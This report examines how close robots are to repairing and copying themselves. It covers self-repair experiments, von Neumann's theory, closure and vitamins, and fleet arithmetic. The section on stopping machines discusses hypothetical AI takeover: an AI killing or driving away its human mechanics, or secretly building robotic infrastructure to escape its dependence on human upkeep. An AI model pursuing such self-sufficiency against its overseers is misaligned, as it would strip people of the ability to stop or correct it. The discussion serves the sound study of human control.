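# Robots that repair and copy themselves: how close they are and what it would change for human control

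## What counts as self-repair and why it matters for control

In robotics, self-repair means that a machine, or another machine in its fleet, restores its lost function without human help. Researchers have mostly had in mind places that mechanics cannot easily reach, such as space or the sea floor. In the related process of self-replication, a machine makes a working copy of itself. Both are rare outside laboratories, and people still provide nearly all the repairs, spare parts, energy and replacements that keep robots running. *Japan's first robot ambulance works the 9-1-1 lines for humanoids* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes a van from the Japanese company GMO that takes an engineer to humanoid robots that have broken down. Hod Lipson, a Columbia University engineer whose laboratory has built several self-assembling robots, doubts that such arrangements can keep up as robots multiply. "We can't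 rely on humans to maintain these machines," he said in Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*.

The need for upkeep also affects human control of AI. An embodied AI, meaning an AI system that acts on the physical world through a machine, depends on working machines, and for now people maintain them. If people can stop a robot by declining to fix it, every repair that robots can do without people weakens that power. The size of this effect depends on the repair, and journalists and engineers use "self-repair" for anything from a backup battery to a machine that builds a copy of itself.

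### A ladder of abilities

Seven abilities make up a rough ladder, from the least demanding to the most.

| Rung | What happens | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate a fault | Something redundant takes over and the machine carries on | An airliner lands on one of its two engines |
| Change behaviour to compensate | The machine finds another way to do the task with a damaged body | A walker with a sprained ankle limps home |
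| Heal a material | A crack or cut closes in the material itself | Skin grows back over a scratch |
| Swap a module | One standard unit comes off and another goes on | Someone changes the batteries in a torch |
| Replace a part in an ordinary bolted machine | The machine comes apart, a new part goes in, and it goes back together | A mechanic fits a new wheel bearing to a car |
| Make the part | The replacement itself has to be produced | A machinist turns a new shaft for an old pump |
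| Copy the whole machine | A second working machine comes into being | A strawberry plant puts out a runner that roots as a new plant |

(The last example is a plant because no household machine does this.)

Tolerating a fault is not, strictly speaking, repair, because the broken part stays broken. Ngo (2025) reports in *China debuts world's first humanoid robot that changes its own batteries* that the Walker S2, a humanoid from the Chinese company UBTECH, switches to a backup battery if its main one fails, which leaves it without a backup. The engineering society ASME published an article titled *A Self-Aware Robot that Repairs Itself* about a cluster of up to two dozen magnetically linked discs that creep towards a light. The cluster keeps moving when some discs malfunction, which is useful, but the experiment described in the article doesn't repair any of them.

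Compensating for damage goes further than tolerating it, because the machine regains an ability it had lost. Researchers in Paris damaged two legs of a six-legged robot, and it found a hopping gait that was faster than its original walk, as Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported. Unlike plain tolerance, this doesn't require the designers to foresee the damage. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) explains that controllers built to work in spite of damage need no diagnosis, but a single controller has to contain the reaction to every fault. An algorithm that searches for a new gait doesn't need those reactions built in. The legs are still broken, though, and Jean-Baptiste Mouret, one of the Paris researchers, told the magazine that a robot might limp back to its base this way, but something else would then have to restore it to full speed.

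Healing restores the material of a robot's body. *VSL-Skin* (2026) presents a robot skin made of small cells with metal struts inside. When an overload cracks a strut, one cycle of melting and setting restores the cell to full function. *Bioinspired soft robotics* (2023) rates healing by comparing a material's stiffness after healing with its stiffness before the damage. That measure suits a skin, but a robot whose skin has healed perfectly still cannot move if its motor has burnt out.

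A failed motor has to be removed and replaced. *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017) divides the job into detecting the failed module, ejecting it and inserting a spare, which requires a supply of spares. Robots on sale can already do a version of this when the part is designed to be easy to remove. UBTECH advertises that its Walker S2 changes its own battery within three minutes.

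Most machines are hard for robots to repair because they have screws, seals, and cables threaded through tight spaces. Engineers at the University of Tokyo got a robot to tighten its own screws, but it could not directly detect whether a given screw was loose, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted by Boing Boing (2019). Damaged machines are even harder to take apart because their parts may not be where the plan shows them. eWeek's *KIT Robot Adapts Mid-Task to Disassemble Broken Machines* describes a German research robot that can detect when its disassembly plan is wrong and choose another approach. The robot has not been deployed commercially.

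Robots that make their own replacement parts are still largely a proposal. In Communications of the ACM, British roboticist Alan Winfield imagined a robot with a built-in 3D printer that could print a replacement for a broken leg. The closest real work in the same article came from Oslo, where researchers printed their robots' structural parts but used off-the-shelf motors and assembled everything by hand.

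The 2017 survey calls self-reproduction the "ultimate form of self-repair", which is why copying is at the top of the ladder. But this ranking holds only when the robots being compared start from similar materials. A robot that copies itself by snapping together finished modules does little more than repeat a module swap, and it may be unable to replace a bearing. A machine that copied itself from ore and sand would need nearly every ability on the lower rungs.

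### Who steers, what goes in, and which machine gets mended

*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes the Truss Link, a bar 28 centimetres long that stretches and contracts and has a magnet at each end. Several bars can join into a larger robot. In one experiment a pyramid-shaped robot found a fresh bar, dropped a "dead" one, picked up the replacement and crawled on. In July 2025 many readers learned of this work through the claim that robots could now heal themselves by eating other robots.

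A person at a keyboard steered the robots in every physical experiment, sometimes by triggering short pre-programmed movements. The operator and the researchers made 37 attempts to fold a flat shape into a pyramid, adjusting the obstacle course as they went, and the first success came on the sixth try after the last adjustment. Columbia Engineering's announcement and Discover magazine both left out the operator, and Price (2025), in *Robots Have Worked up an Appetite*, called the result a "self-repairing robot system".

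That label is defensible, since no person touched the robot. But the repair was teleoperated, meaning that a person steered it from a distance, rather than autonomous, meaning that no person chose or steered the actions. The operator saw what was wrong and decided how to fix it, so the robot still depended on people. A teleoperated success does show that the hardware can do the job. Autonomous repair would then require something to replace the operator, possibly an AI system.

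In much of the field, it is similarly unclear whether a robot or a person is in control, and film of a robot at work does not settle the question. The Canadian Space Agency (2014) announced "the first robotic self-repair in space", in which Dextre, a robot on the International Space Station, would replace two cameras on the robotic system it is part of. Universe Today's *Space Robot Fixes Itself, Takes Selfie* noted that controllers on the ground performed the work. Atlas, the humanoid made by the American company Boston Dynamics, can run autonomously or be controlled with a virtual-reality headset or a tablet, according to The Robot Report. WBUR (2026) reported that an engineer was piloting it from nearby at its first public demonstration in January 2026.

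It also matters what the machine starts from. In the Truss Link work, "consuming" another robot means attaching a finished module with its motors, battery and electronics already inside, each costing more than $200 in materials. Wyder and colleagues state this openly in their definition of robot metabolism, which allows a robot to take in energy and material "in the form of robots or robot parts", but nothing of a new type. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that copied itself. Under teleoperation, it collected as many loose modules as it had itself, and these folded into a second robot of the same shape and broke away. Each module came with two motors, a battery and a microcontroller, so this is self-replication from ready-made modules, a very long way from self-replication from raw material. Theorists use "closure" for the share of its needs that a system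 can supply itself, and "vitamins" for the parts it must get from outside.

Finally, the "self" in self-repair can be one robot or a whole fleet. *ALOHA Unleashed* (2024) describes a pair of robot arms that learned from human demonstrations to fit a replacement finger to another robot. The arms chose their own movements, though they failed from some starting positions, such as when the finger lay upside down. For human control, it matters little that no robot there repaired itself. Most robots can reach only some parts of their own bodies, but a fleet whose members could repair one another would need no human mechanic, even if none of them could repair itself.

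"Self-repair" sometimes means repair by the customer rather than by the robot. The specification sheet for Atlas from Boston Dynamics (2026) lists "customer self-repair", meaning that the customer's staff can do the repairs without calling the manufacturer.

### What a robot consists of and what wears out

*Pure Vision Language Action (VLA) Models* (2025), a survey of AI models that steer robots, lists a robot's four core components as sensors, actuators, a power system and a control unit. A frame holds them together. An actuator moves a joint. It is usually an electric motor with gears that trade speed for force and bearings that let the shafts turn freely. A robot needs many actuators, and they are not cheap. *AGILOped* (2025), which describes a deliberately simple open-source humanoid, lists ten of them at $545 each.

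Nearly all of a robot's parts wear, at different speeds. Gears and bearings wear from friction and from the shock of each footstep. Batteries lose capacity as they charge and discharge. Heat is a more general problem. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) notes that motors under heavy use produce heat that shortens the life of components, and that the graphics processors (GPUs) running the robot's AI model need active cooling. The frame lasts longest, but metal that bends under load many thousands of times eventually cracks.

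A robot mechanic would need to be good with connectors and wiring as well as motors. Figure, an American company, ran its humanoids at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they loaded sheet metal for more than 1,250 hours. The forearm failed most often, according to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. It packed three directions of wrist movement, a circuit board and moving cables into a small, hot space, and the company removed the board and the moving cables from the next model. Weight-saving design may make repairs harder still. *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (2025) describes a robot, ARTEMIS, that uses as few fasteners as possible and whose motor housings form part of the load-bearing legs.

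ARTEMIS carries its computer on board, a small desktop machine with an ordinary graphics card, but a robot's control unit can also be somewhere else. *Humanoid Factors* notes that motors and GPUs drain a humanoid's battery the most, which is one reason to run a large model in a data centre and send its instructions over a network. The AI system's body then includes the data centre's chips, cooling and power supply, as well as the link to the robot, and all of these need upkeep. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, stresses how many people this involves, from those who keep the electricity grid running to those who manufacture GPUs. A fleet that could rebuild all its own arms would still stop if the servers controlling it failed and nobody replaced them.

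### Stopping a machine at once and withholding upkeep

People can stop an embodied AI in two ways. The first is shutdown, which takes effect at once when someone sends a stop command, presses a button or cuts the power. If the model runs in a data centre, cutting the power to one robot stops only that robot, while cutting the power to the data centre stops the model that steers all of them. The second is to withhold upkeep. If people stop repairing the machines, delivering spare parts and replacing what has worn out, the machines fail one after another.

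A robot that can change its own battery is harder to stop by refusing to recharge it. Boston Dynamics says Atlas runs for four hours on a charge, or two with heavy lifting, so without recharging it would stop the same day. But Atlas can swap its own battery in about three minutes, and a spent one recharges in an hour and a half. With a few spare batteries, it could keep itself powered for as long as the charging station has electricity. Withholding spare parts would take longer to have an effect. Figure reported minimal hardware failures over 1,250 hours at BMW, so a refusal to service its robots might have gone unnoticed for weeks.

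Dependence on human upkeep might help people keep control in three ways. First, it could set a time limit. An AI that had killed or driven away its human mechanics could run only as long as its machines and stores lasted, unless it had already become what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* explains that a self-sufficient AI needs no human labour, physical or mental, to maintain itself and grow. AI Impacts argues that, because of this dependence on people, an AI that killed everyone would destroy the system that sustains it.

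If an AI system depends on people for repairs, parts and power, they could also refuse to provide them. Technicians can stay at home, suppliers can stop shipping and a grid operator can disconnect a site. None of this requires the AI's cooperation, so in principle people could do it even if the system ignored every stop command.

People might be able to see an AI trying to end its dependence on them. It would need robots, factories and eventually chip plants, and AI Impacts adds that it would have to test whether it could run the whole supply chain before relying on it to survive. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, argues that the robotic infrastructure would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, and that hiding it could be difficult. In the post's scenario, the AI starts building quickly and in secret because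 it would be most vulnerable to attack at that stage.

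## Theory of machines that repair and copy themselves

Around 1950, the mathematician John von Neumann answered two objections to the idea that a machine could copy itself. People had long doubted that a machine could build another as complicated as itself, since factories build simpler things, such as cars. The second objection was that a machine that built its own copy from a plan would have to carry the plan inside it, so the plan would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on forever. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), which reports on a 1980 NASA summer study, lists both objections and explains von Neumann's answers.

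### Von Neumann's constructor

Von Neumann split the job between three units. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, calls them a building unit, a copying unit and a control unit. The building unit, A, is a constructor: it follows a description on a tape and builds the machine described, X, from loose parts. Write that description as φ(X). The copying unit, B, duplicates any tape without acting on it. The control unit, C, switches the other two on in the right order. In its simplest form, one round goes like this:

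1. C starts A, which reads φ(X) and builds X.
2. C starts B, which reads the same tape again and makes a second one.
3. C attaches the second tape to X and switches X on.

So far this describes a flexible factory, where X could be a lawnmower or any other machine that A can build from its stock of parts. A + B + C is also such a machine. If the tape holds φ(A + B + C), the process produces A + B + C carrying the tape φ(A + B + C), which is a copy of what it started with.

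The puzzle about plans disappears because the machine uses the tape in two ways. A follows it and B copies it, so the tape has to describe the three units but not itself. Living cells work in much the same way, reading their genes to make proteins and copying the genes separately. If the tape also describes a further machine, D, every generation builds a D along with its own copy, and an error in the description of D passes to all later generations.

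Von Neumann only sketched this argument for machines made of physical parts. His rigorous proof concerns an infinite grid of squares, each of which is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. He designed a pattern on this grid that can build any pattern of inactive squares, including an inactive copy of itself, which it then switches on. The proof shows that self-copying involves no contradiction, but not that anyone could build a self-copying machine from physical parts.

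The sketch of the physical machine also makes the problem easier by assuming a ready supply of parts. The machine floats among spare parts, picks one up, tests it, and throws it back if it is the wrong one. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that these parts are simply provided and are already fairly sophisticated. The choice of parts can make the problem trivial, since a robot that only had to put a fuse into an otherwise finished robot would easily "reproduce". Von Neumann knew this and said that the parts should be "neither too large nor too small", leaving the choice to common sense. He also set aside questions of force and fuel, and admitted that by taking the parts as given he might have left out the more important half of the problem.

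The proof doesn't show that a machine can repair itself either. A constructor on von Neumann's board builds in space that it has to assume is empty. It cannot work out what state an unfamiliar square is in, so, as Freitas and Gilbreath note, it has very little ability to repair another machine or itself. A repairer has to find out what is already there and what is wrong with it. Laing's model machines, designed in the 1970s, came closer to this because they could inspect another machine part by part without taking it apart.

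Newer models still assume a supply of ready-made parts. In *Mechanical Self-replication*, Lano (2024) simulated small machines that sort, copy and build, all made from five types of block in essentially unlimited supply. Blocks glued together can never separate, which keeps the simulation manageable but also means that nothing breaks, so the model cannot address upkeep.

### Measuring how hard the copying is

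If free parts can make self-replication trivial, it would help to have a number for how much of the work the machine really does. Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, proposes the degree of self-replication:

degree = complexity of the whole system ÷ complexity of its parts

A bacterium builds itself from millions of small molecules, so its degree might be in the millions. Chirikjian puts the physical replicators built so far at tens or hundreds. When the parts differ a lot in complexity, the measure divides by the complexity of the most complicated one. This matters for robots because a microprocessor is a single, very complex part. A robot that cast its own frame from sand but needed a finished processor would still have a low degree.

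The measure is weak because complexity has no agreed unit. Chirikjian suggests counting solid pieces, the energy or number of steps needed to make something, or the length of the computer program that would produce it. These methods could give very different scores for the same robot, so the measure is more useful for comparing designs scored by the same method than for describing a single design.

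Any choice of unit also involves a trade-off. A more complex machine can work from simpler inputs, perhaps even ore, but it has more of itself to copy.

Disorder among the parts makes copying harder too. Picking parts from a neat array is easy. Finding them in a heap, recognising them and turning them the right way up is much harder, and Chirikjian measures the difference with entropy. If the parts can lie in several arrangements with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

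H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions a robot must answer to know how the parts lie. Take a cube with six different faces that someone has dropped into a square slot. It can sit there in 24 ways, and if all are equally likely the entropy is log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. Twenty such cubes come to about 92 bits. A plain cube looks the same in all 24 positions, so its entropy is zero. (The cubes are an illustration, not an example from the paper.) Symmetrical parts help because there are fewer wrong ways to fit them, and so do trays and fences that limit where parts can go.

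By this measure, repair may well be harder than copying, because designers can arrange new parts in a factory as neatly as they like but can't control how a crushed forearm or a snapped cable will lie.

### Closure and vitamins

Closure is the share of its needs that a system can supply itself. It has three common measures. Closure by mass divides the mass of the parts the system can make by the mass of all its parts. Closure by number does the same with a count of individual parts, so 500 identical screws count as 500 parts. Closure by kind counts each type of part once, so the same screws count as one.

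The three can differ widely for one machine. Here is an invented robot that can make its own frame, covers and fasteners but not its motors, bearings, sensors or chips:

| Counted by | Whole robot | What the robots can make | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 100 kg | 70 kg | 70% |
| Number of parts | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Kind of part | 50 | 20 | 40% |

Without deliveries, this robot cannot make any working copies. The same would be true if it made everything except one kind of chip weighing a few grams, even though its closure by mass would then be above 99%. Space engineers like closure by mass because it shows how much has to be shipped, but it is a poor guide to whether the machine could copy itself without deliveries. For that, closure by kind has to reach 100%, at least for the parts the machine cannot work without.

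Closure is easier to achieve for repair than for copying because repair needs only the parts that fail within the period of interest. A system with poor closure for copying could therefore have good closure for a year of repairs.

Freitas and Gilbreath cite earlier studies of manufacturing in space that found 90–96% closure was attainable for particular products. The remaining 4–10%, the vitamins, could include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The NASA study also pointed out that a system that can make every part must still make enough of each, and make them fast enough.

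Closure applies to energy and information as well as matter. Information here means the control of everything the factory does. A lunar factory that operators on Earth steered by remote control would lack closure of information even if it made all its own parts. In one of the study's two designs, people could override the factory's controls at any time (*Feasibility* section).

Is full closure possible? The human economy already makes all the machines that it uses to make machines, so some set of machines, with people to run them, can do it. The study also gives a simple test. Suppose a design starts with P parts, and making each part requires on average r new parts in the form of extra tools, which themselves need making. The total is

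P + Pr + Pr² + … = P ÷ (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. With r at 0.5 the design doubles in size, and with r at 0.99 it grows a hundredfold. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. Two contributors to the study, von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, argued that the list must be finite, since there are only so many kinds of part and one machine can make several of them. But finite can still be enormous, and Freitas and Gilbreath concede that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

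### The last few per cent

The NASA team nevertheless proposed a specific size, a 100-tonne "seed" that would land on the Moon, dig up soil, refine it, make parts and assemble them. It would produce its own mass in machinery every working year. If each seed made only copies of itself, there would be 512 seeds after ten working years.

The team chose the 100-tonne figure partly for convenience. *Feasibility* gives several reasons, including that 100 tonnes was about what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon, that it lay between earlier estimates, and that a definite figure would help people picture the idea. The team's estimates for the subsystems added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes. The lower total adds up only if it excludes a 3-tonne electronics plant, which the table shows in brackets. The design covers the mine and machine shop reasonably well, but gives much less detail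 on how the factory would make its own computers.

The study's best evidence on closure concerns chemical elements. For each element, the team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory must process to get what it needs for one kilogram of machinery:

R = O ÷ (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the machinery, I its share of the soil, and E the fraction that the refinery recovers, which the team took to be 0.93. Lunar soil is 13.2% iron, so a machine that is half iron needs about 4 kg of soil per kilogram for its iron. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million. If the same machine is 1% copper, which is a modest amount for something full of motors, that 1% needs about 750 kg of soil. (The machine is an illustration, while the soil figures are the study's.)

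The same thing happened with the team's more realistic lists. Closure passed 90% when the factory processed between 2 and 14 kg of soil per kilogram of output. Reaching 100% took 45 kg for a design restricted to 18 elements, and 2,984 kg for one that used the 84 elements of American industry. Freitas and Gilbreath conclude that it may be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and import the rest, or to design the machines around whatever the local soil contains. These figures cover only closure of elements, so a factory that reached 100% could still be unable to turn its silicon into chips.

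*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes a space industry in which successive generations of machines would make more of their own electronics. Metzger and colleagues call nearly full closure "vastly easier" than full closure, because chip-making equipment is heavy and would take up much of a young industry's effort. They would therefore start with about 7.7 tonnes of machines that cannot copy themselves, which would build a cruder second generation. The third generation would make 90% of its electronics, and the next three 95%, 99% and 100%. Earth would send whole machines at first, then boxes of electronics, then only chips.

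The plan has to go beyond 95% closure because imports grow with the industry. If 5% of every new machine has to come from Earth, the first doubling of a 100-tonne stock requires 5 tonnes of imports and the tenth requires 2,560. In the model by Metzger and colleagues, the industry reaches full closure early enough to keep the total launched from Earth to 12 tonnes for slow growth or 41 tonnes for fast growth. The slow version ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and the fast version with up to 40,000.

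These totals deserve some caution because the percentages for electronics are targets that Metzger and colleagues entered into a spreadsheet, not figures derived from a design for a lunar chip plant. They expected that after another couple of decades of progress in dexterity, vision and autonomy, robots would build chip-making machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. The model is therefore good evidence that incomplete closure becomes expensive, but weak evidence that robots could achieve full closure.

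In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) aimed for partial closure. They designed a spacecraft of under 100 kg that would scoop up asteroid material with a robotic arm, print metal parts from it and assemble them into new probes. They estimated that it could copy about 70% of its mass (47 kg), with the other 23 kg brought from Earth.

The 23 kg includes the computers, radios, sensors and solar cells. In Borgue and Hein's design, the circuitry and power cables for the arm, the printer and the thrusters also come from Earth. The probe makes only the brackets and mechanical supports entirely by itself. The 47 kg seems to include all the digging and printing equipment, even the wiring from Earth, so the true share is probably a little under 70%. Without supplies from Earth, a probe could print brackets, arms and housings but couldn't make them move. Borgue and Hein say that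 the copying ends when the parts brought along run out.

The design might still save money. Counting launch costs alone, they found that at 70% closure the probe becomes cheaper than ordinary ones after about 17 copies, or after only 7 if closure rises to 75%. But probes with 70% closure would still depend on Earth.

Other designs rely on a store of vitamins too. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) simulates four robots turning an asteroid into the framework of a space station in twelve years. Along the way, they build about 3,000 robots like themselves and more than 23,500 simpler machines, using mostly eighteenth- and nineteenth-century technology. Jensen describes this as near 100% closure, but that includes several thousand circuit-board modules packed in the original rocket, and once these run out, the robots can't build any more of their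 own kind.

Chirikjian sees this dependence as a safety feature, because whoever supplies the vitamins can limit the replicator's growth. A replicator that made all its own parts could go on copying itself for generations. But in the plan of Metzger and colleagues, needing outside parts also makes growth expensive, so anyone trying to expand such an industry cheaply would have a strong reason to eliminate that need.

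### Three worked examples

These examples use invented numbers to show how a shortage of vitamins, repair time or spare modules would limit a fleet of robots.

**Illustration 1: a store of vitamins.** One machine copies itself every month, and so does every copy. Each copy uses one set of vitamins from a store of 1,000. Nothing breaks, and everything else is plentiful. After nine months there are 2⁹ = 512 machines, and 511 sets have been used. The tenth doubling needs another 512 sets, but only 489 are left, so the fleet reaches 1,001 machines instead of 1,024.

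From then on, the fleet grows only as fast as new sets arrive. At 50 sets a month, the next doubling takes 20 months instead of one. A store ten times as large would have allowed ten times as many machines, but would have extended the monthly doubling by only about 3.3 months. The number of sets in the store therefore determines how large the fleet can get without deliveries, however fast it copies itself.

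**Illustration 2: repair time.** Each hour that a robot operates creates h hours of repair work, all done by robots. Assume that repair work wears a robot out as fast as any other work, and that parts are free and always available. If the fleet operates for T hours in total, it needs hT hours of repair. Repairs therefore take up a share h of its operating time, leaving 1 − h for other work.

When h is 0.1, the fleet spends a tenth of its time on its own upkeep, which is a minor nuisance. At 0.5 it spends half its time that way, and at 0.9 it has to operate for ten hours to do one hour of other work. At 1 it has no time for other work, and above 1 robots break down faster than the working ones can repair them.

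This problem is easy to miss when people do the repairs, because their hours don't come out of the fleet's. Suppose people need 12 minutes to maintain a robot for each hour it runs, so h is 0.2. If robot mechanics succeed at every repair but take five times as long, h becomes 1 and the fleet has no time for any work except repairing itself.

**Illustration 3: cannibalisation.** A robot has 20 modules, each of a different kind, and stops if any one of them fails. Each module has a mean life of 2,000 hours and a constant failure rate, so an old module is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Modules fail independently of one another. The robot therefore fails at a rate of 20 ÷ 2,000 = 0.01 per hour, which gives it a mean life of 100 hours.

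A large fleet of N such robots with no new parts lasts longer if any robot can use working modules from a broken one. If swaps take no time and always succeed, and there is always a robot able to make them, about N × exp(−t/2000) modules of each kind still work after t hours, and the fleet can assemble about that many working robots. Without swapping, about N × exp(−t/100) robots still work. Of 10,000 robots, about 6,065 are still running after 1,000 hours with swapping, and probably none without it. Swapping raises the mean life twentyfold, from 100 hours to 2,000, but the fleet still shrinks, and only about 67 robots are left after 10,000 hours.

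The twentyfold gain depends heavily on the assumption that modules fail at a constant rate. If every module wore out after exactly 2,000 hours, a robot would last 2,000 hours without swaps, and swapping would add nothing. Real gears and batteries wear out with use, so the gain is likely to be smaller.

The calculation also assumes that every working robot runs all the time. If modules don't age in storage, the fleet could instead run 100 of its 10,000 robots at a time and keep the rest as spares. It could work about 20 million robot-hours either way, but with 100 robots running, that would take 200,000 hours, or nearly 23 years. Refusing to supply parts would limit how much work such a fleet could do, but it would not set a date by which the last robot stops.

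## Experiments on robots that adapt to damage or heal their materials

A robot that loses the use of a leg can often keep going if its software finds another way to move, which roboticists call compensation. Some materials can also close up after a cut or crack. Neither process requires a spare part, so people cannot prevent either by withholding one.

### Working out what has changed

A robot can detect a fault by comparing its commands with its sensor readings. If the controller commands a knee to bend to 40 degrees and the joint sensor keeps reading 10, something is wrong. Some robots then use a self-model, a simulation of the robot's own body. The software corrects the model until its predictions match the sensors again, and uses it to plan new movements. Other robots search for a movement that works without first diagnosing the fault.

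Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built an early self-modelling robot in 2006. It had four legs, eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, and it started without a description of how its parts fitted together. After each movement, the software produced 15 candidate models that might explain the tilt readings. It chose the next movement for which the models' predictions differed most, because the result would rule out more of them. In 13 of 30 runs, the software produced a model with the parts connected correctly after 16 movements.

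The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. After another 16 movements, the software's estimate of the leg's new length was off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with about 5 cm when it chose movements at random. The robot used the corrected model to find a new way to move forward.

Bongard told Scientific American that the main advance was that the robot recovered by building a model of itself. The model also kept the number of movements low, whereas earlier robots might have needed hundreds of thousands of attempts. Bongard pointed out that a planetary rover trying that many "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff". But after the damage, the software could only change the lengths of the limbs in its model, so it was much better suited to a snapped leg than a seized joint.

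Later self-models learn from images. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a model to predict which points in space a robot's body occupies, with an error of about 1% of the workspace. Hu, Lin and Lipson report in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) that such methods relied on five carefully calibrated depth cameras. Their own method used one ordinary camera.

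To imitate damage, Hu and colleagues fitted a bent link to an arm with four joints. The camera images no longer matched the model's predictions, and retraining the model on new images reduced the mismatch. They tried retraining with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images. They measured recovery by how well the model predicted the arm's shape, which does not establish that the bent arm could do its old tasks.

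A robot in the field can't rely on an external camera, so *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) uses a legged robot's own camera and detects damage when the robot's actual motion differs from the predicted motion. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) uses a motion sensor instead of a camera. The sensor records the damaged robot walking with its normal gait, and software searches for the set of lost or failed limbs that would best explain the recording.

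### Learning to limp by trial and error

The six-legged Paris robot that found a hopping gait, mentioned earlier, had no self-diagnosis. Older search methods started from scratch after an injury, and Mouret told Communications of the ACM that a robot would search for about 20 minutes, try something and find that it didn't work. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, moved most of the searching to before the damage. It works like this:

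1. Before the robot goes into use, a computer simulates millions of ways of walking and stores about 13,000 good ones on a map. Gaits that use each leg for similar shares of the time lie close together.
2. When the robot slows down, it tries the most promising gait on the map and measures its speed with a depth camera.
3. If that gait does badly, the software lowers its predictions for that gait and its neighbours, and chooses another.
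4. The search ends when a gait reaches at least 90% of the best speed that the map still predicts.

A single failed attempt can therefore rule out a family of gaits that rely on the broken leg. Cully and colleagues ran 40 tests for each condition and compared the results with those of a standard hand-designed gait. The speeds for the new gaits are medians.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found by the robot (m/s) |
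|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg tip | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the robot typically took 66 seconds and eight attempts to adapt. The same method worked on an arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. Cully and colleagues damaged its joints in 14 different ways, and the arm usually recovered in under 30 seconds.

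Because the method doesn't depend on the cause of a problem, it also handles problems other than damage. Communications of the ACM reported that the robot once had trouble walking after someone polished the laboratory floor, and it had to find a new gait.

### Controllers that practise with faults

Newer controllers adapt faster because they were trained on broken robots in simulation. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a controller on 8,192 simulated four-legged robots at once. In each run, a random joint lost some or all of its power at a random moment. During training, one neural network scored the movements with access to the true state of every joint, while the network that controlled the robot had to infer the fault from sensor readings. It got most of the information it needed by comparing the current readings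 with those from a fiftieth of a second earlier.

The real robot, Kyon, weighs 68 kg. Heavy robots can't regain their balance with many quick steps as small ones can, so the controller also learned to adjust the timing of its steps. Kyon kept walking on flat ground when software cut the torque of one rear knee motor to simulate a failure. This was a demonstration, with no count of how often it succeeded.

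*FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on a harder task. A four-legged robot with an arm had to pick up an object from the ground and put it on a table while one leg joint was weak, dead or locked. Part of the controller estimates which joint has failed, and another part stops the robot from leaning on that leg as it reaches. The table shows the number of successes in 20 physical trials per condition.

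| Table height | Joint weakened | Joint without power | Joint locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 19 | 18 | 16 |
| 75 cm | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| 90 cm | 16 | 13 | 9 |

Across all 180 trials, the robot placed the object in 139 and stayed on its feet in 164. The results for locked joints are especially useful because the controller had trained only on weakened and dead motors. The robot sometimes stayed upright but failed to reach the highest table because the controller limited how far its body could tilt.

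*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) tested whether a controller can cope with damage it has never practised. The researchers trained the controller on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. Its memory covers up to about 18 seconds, compared with the usual fraction of a second. When the researchers locked one knee of a real four-legged robot through its software, the robot tipped forward, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after 2–3 seconds.

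Liu and colleagues also cut off the robot's lower legs. At first it stepped in place, but after 7–8 seconds it was walking on what remained by swinging its thighs widely. A caption in the same paper gives the time as tens of seconds. They don't report how often such attempts failed.

Nearly all of this work concerns walking, but a robot that repairs things needs working hands, and a fault in a single finger joint can make a hand drop an object. Deng, Liu and colleagues kept a controller trained on a healthy hand and added a second network that makes limited corrections to its commands (*Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults*, 2026). In simulation, this improved the hand's performance under six kinds of fault, and the controller also ran on a real hand. The faults were again simulated in software, one joint at a time. Deng and colleagues note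 that these faults imitate errors in the commands reaching a joint, not physical failures of its motor.

### What a limp costs

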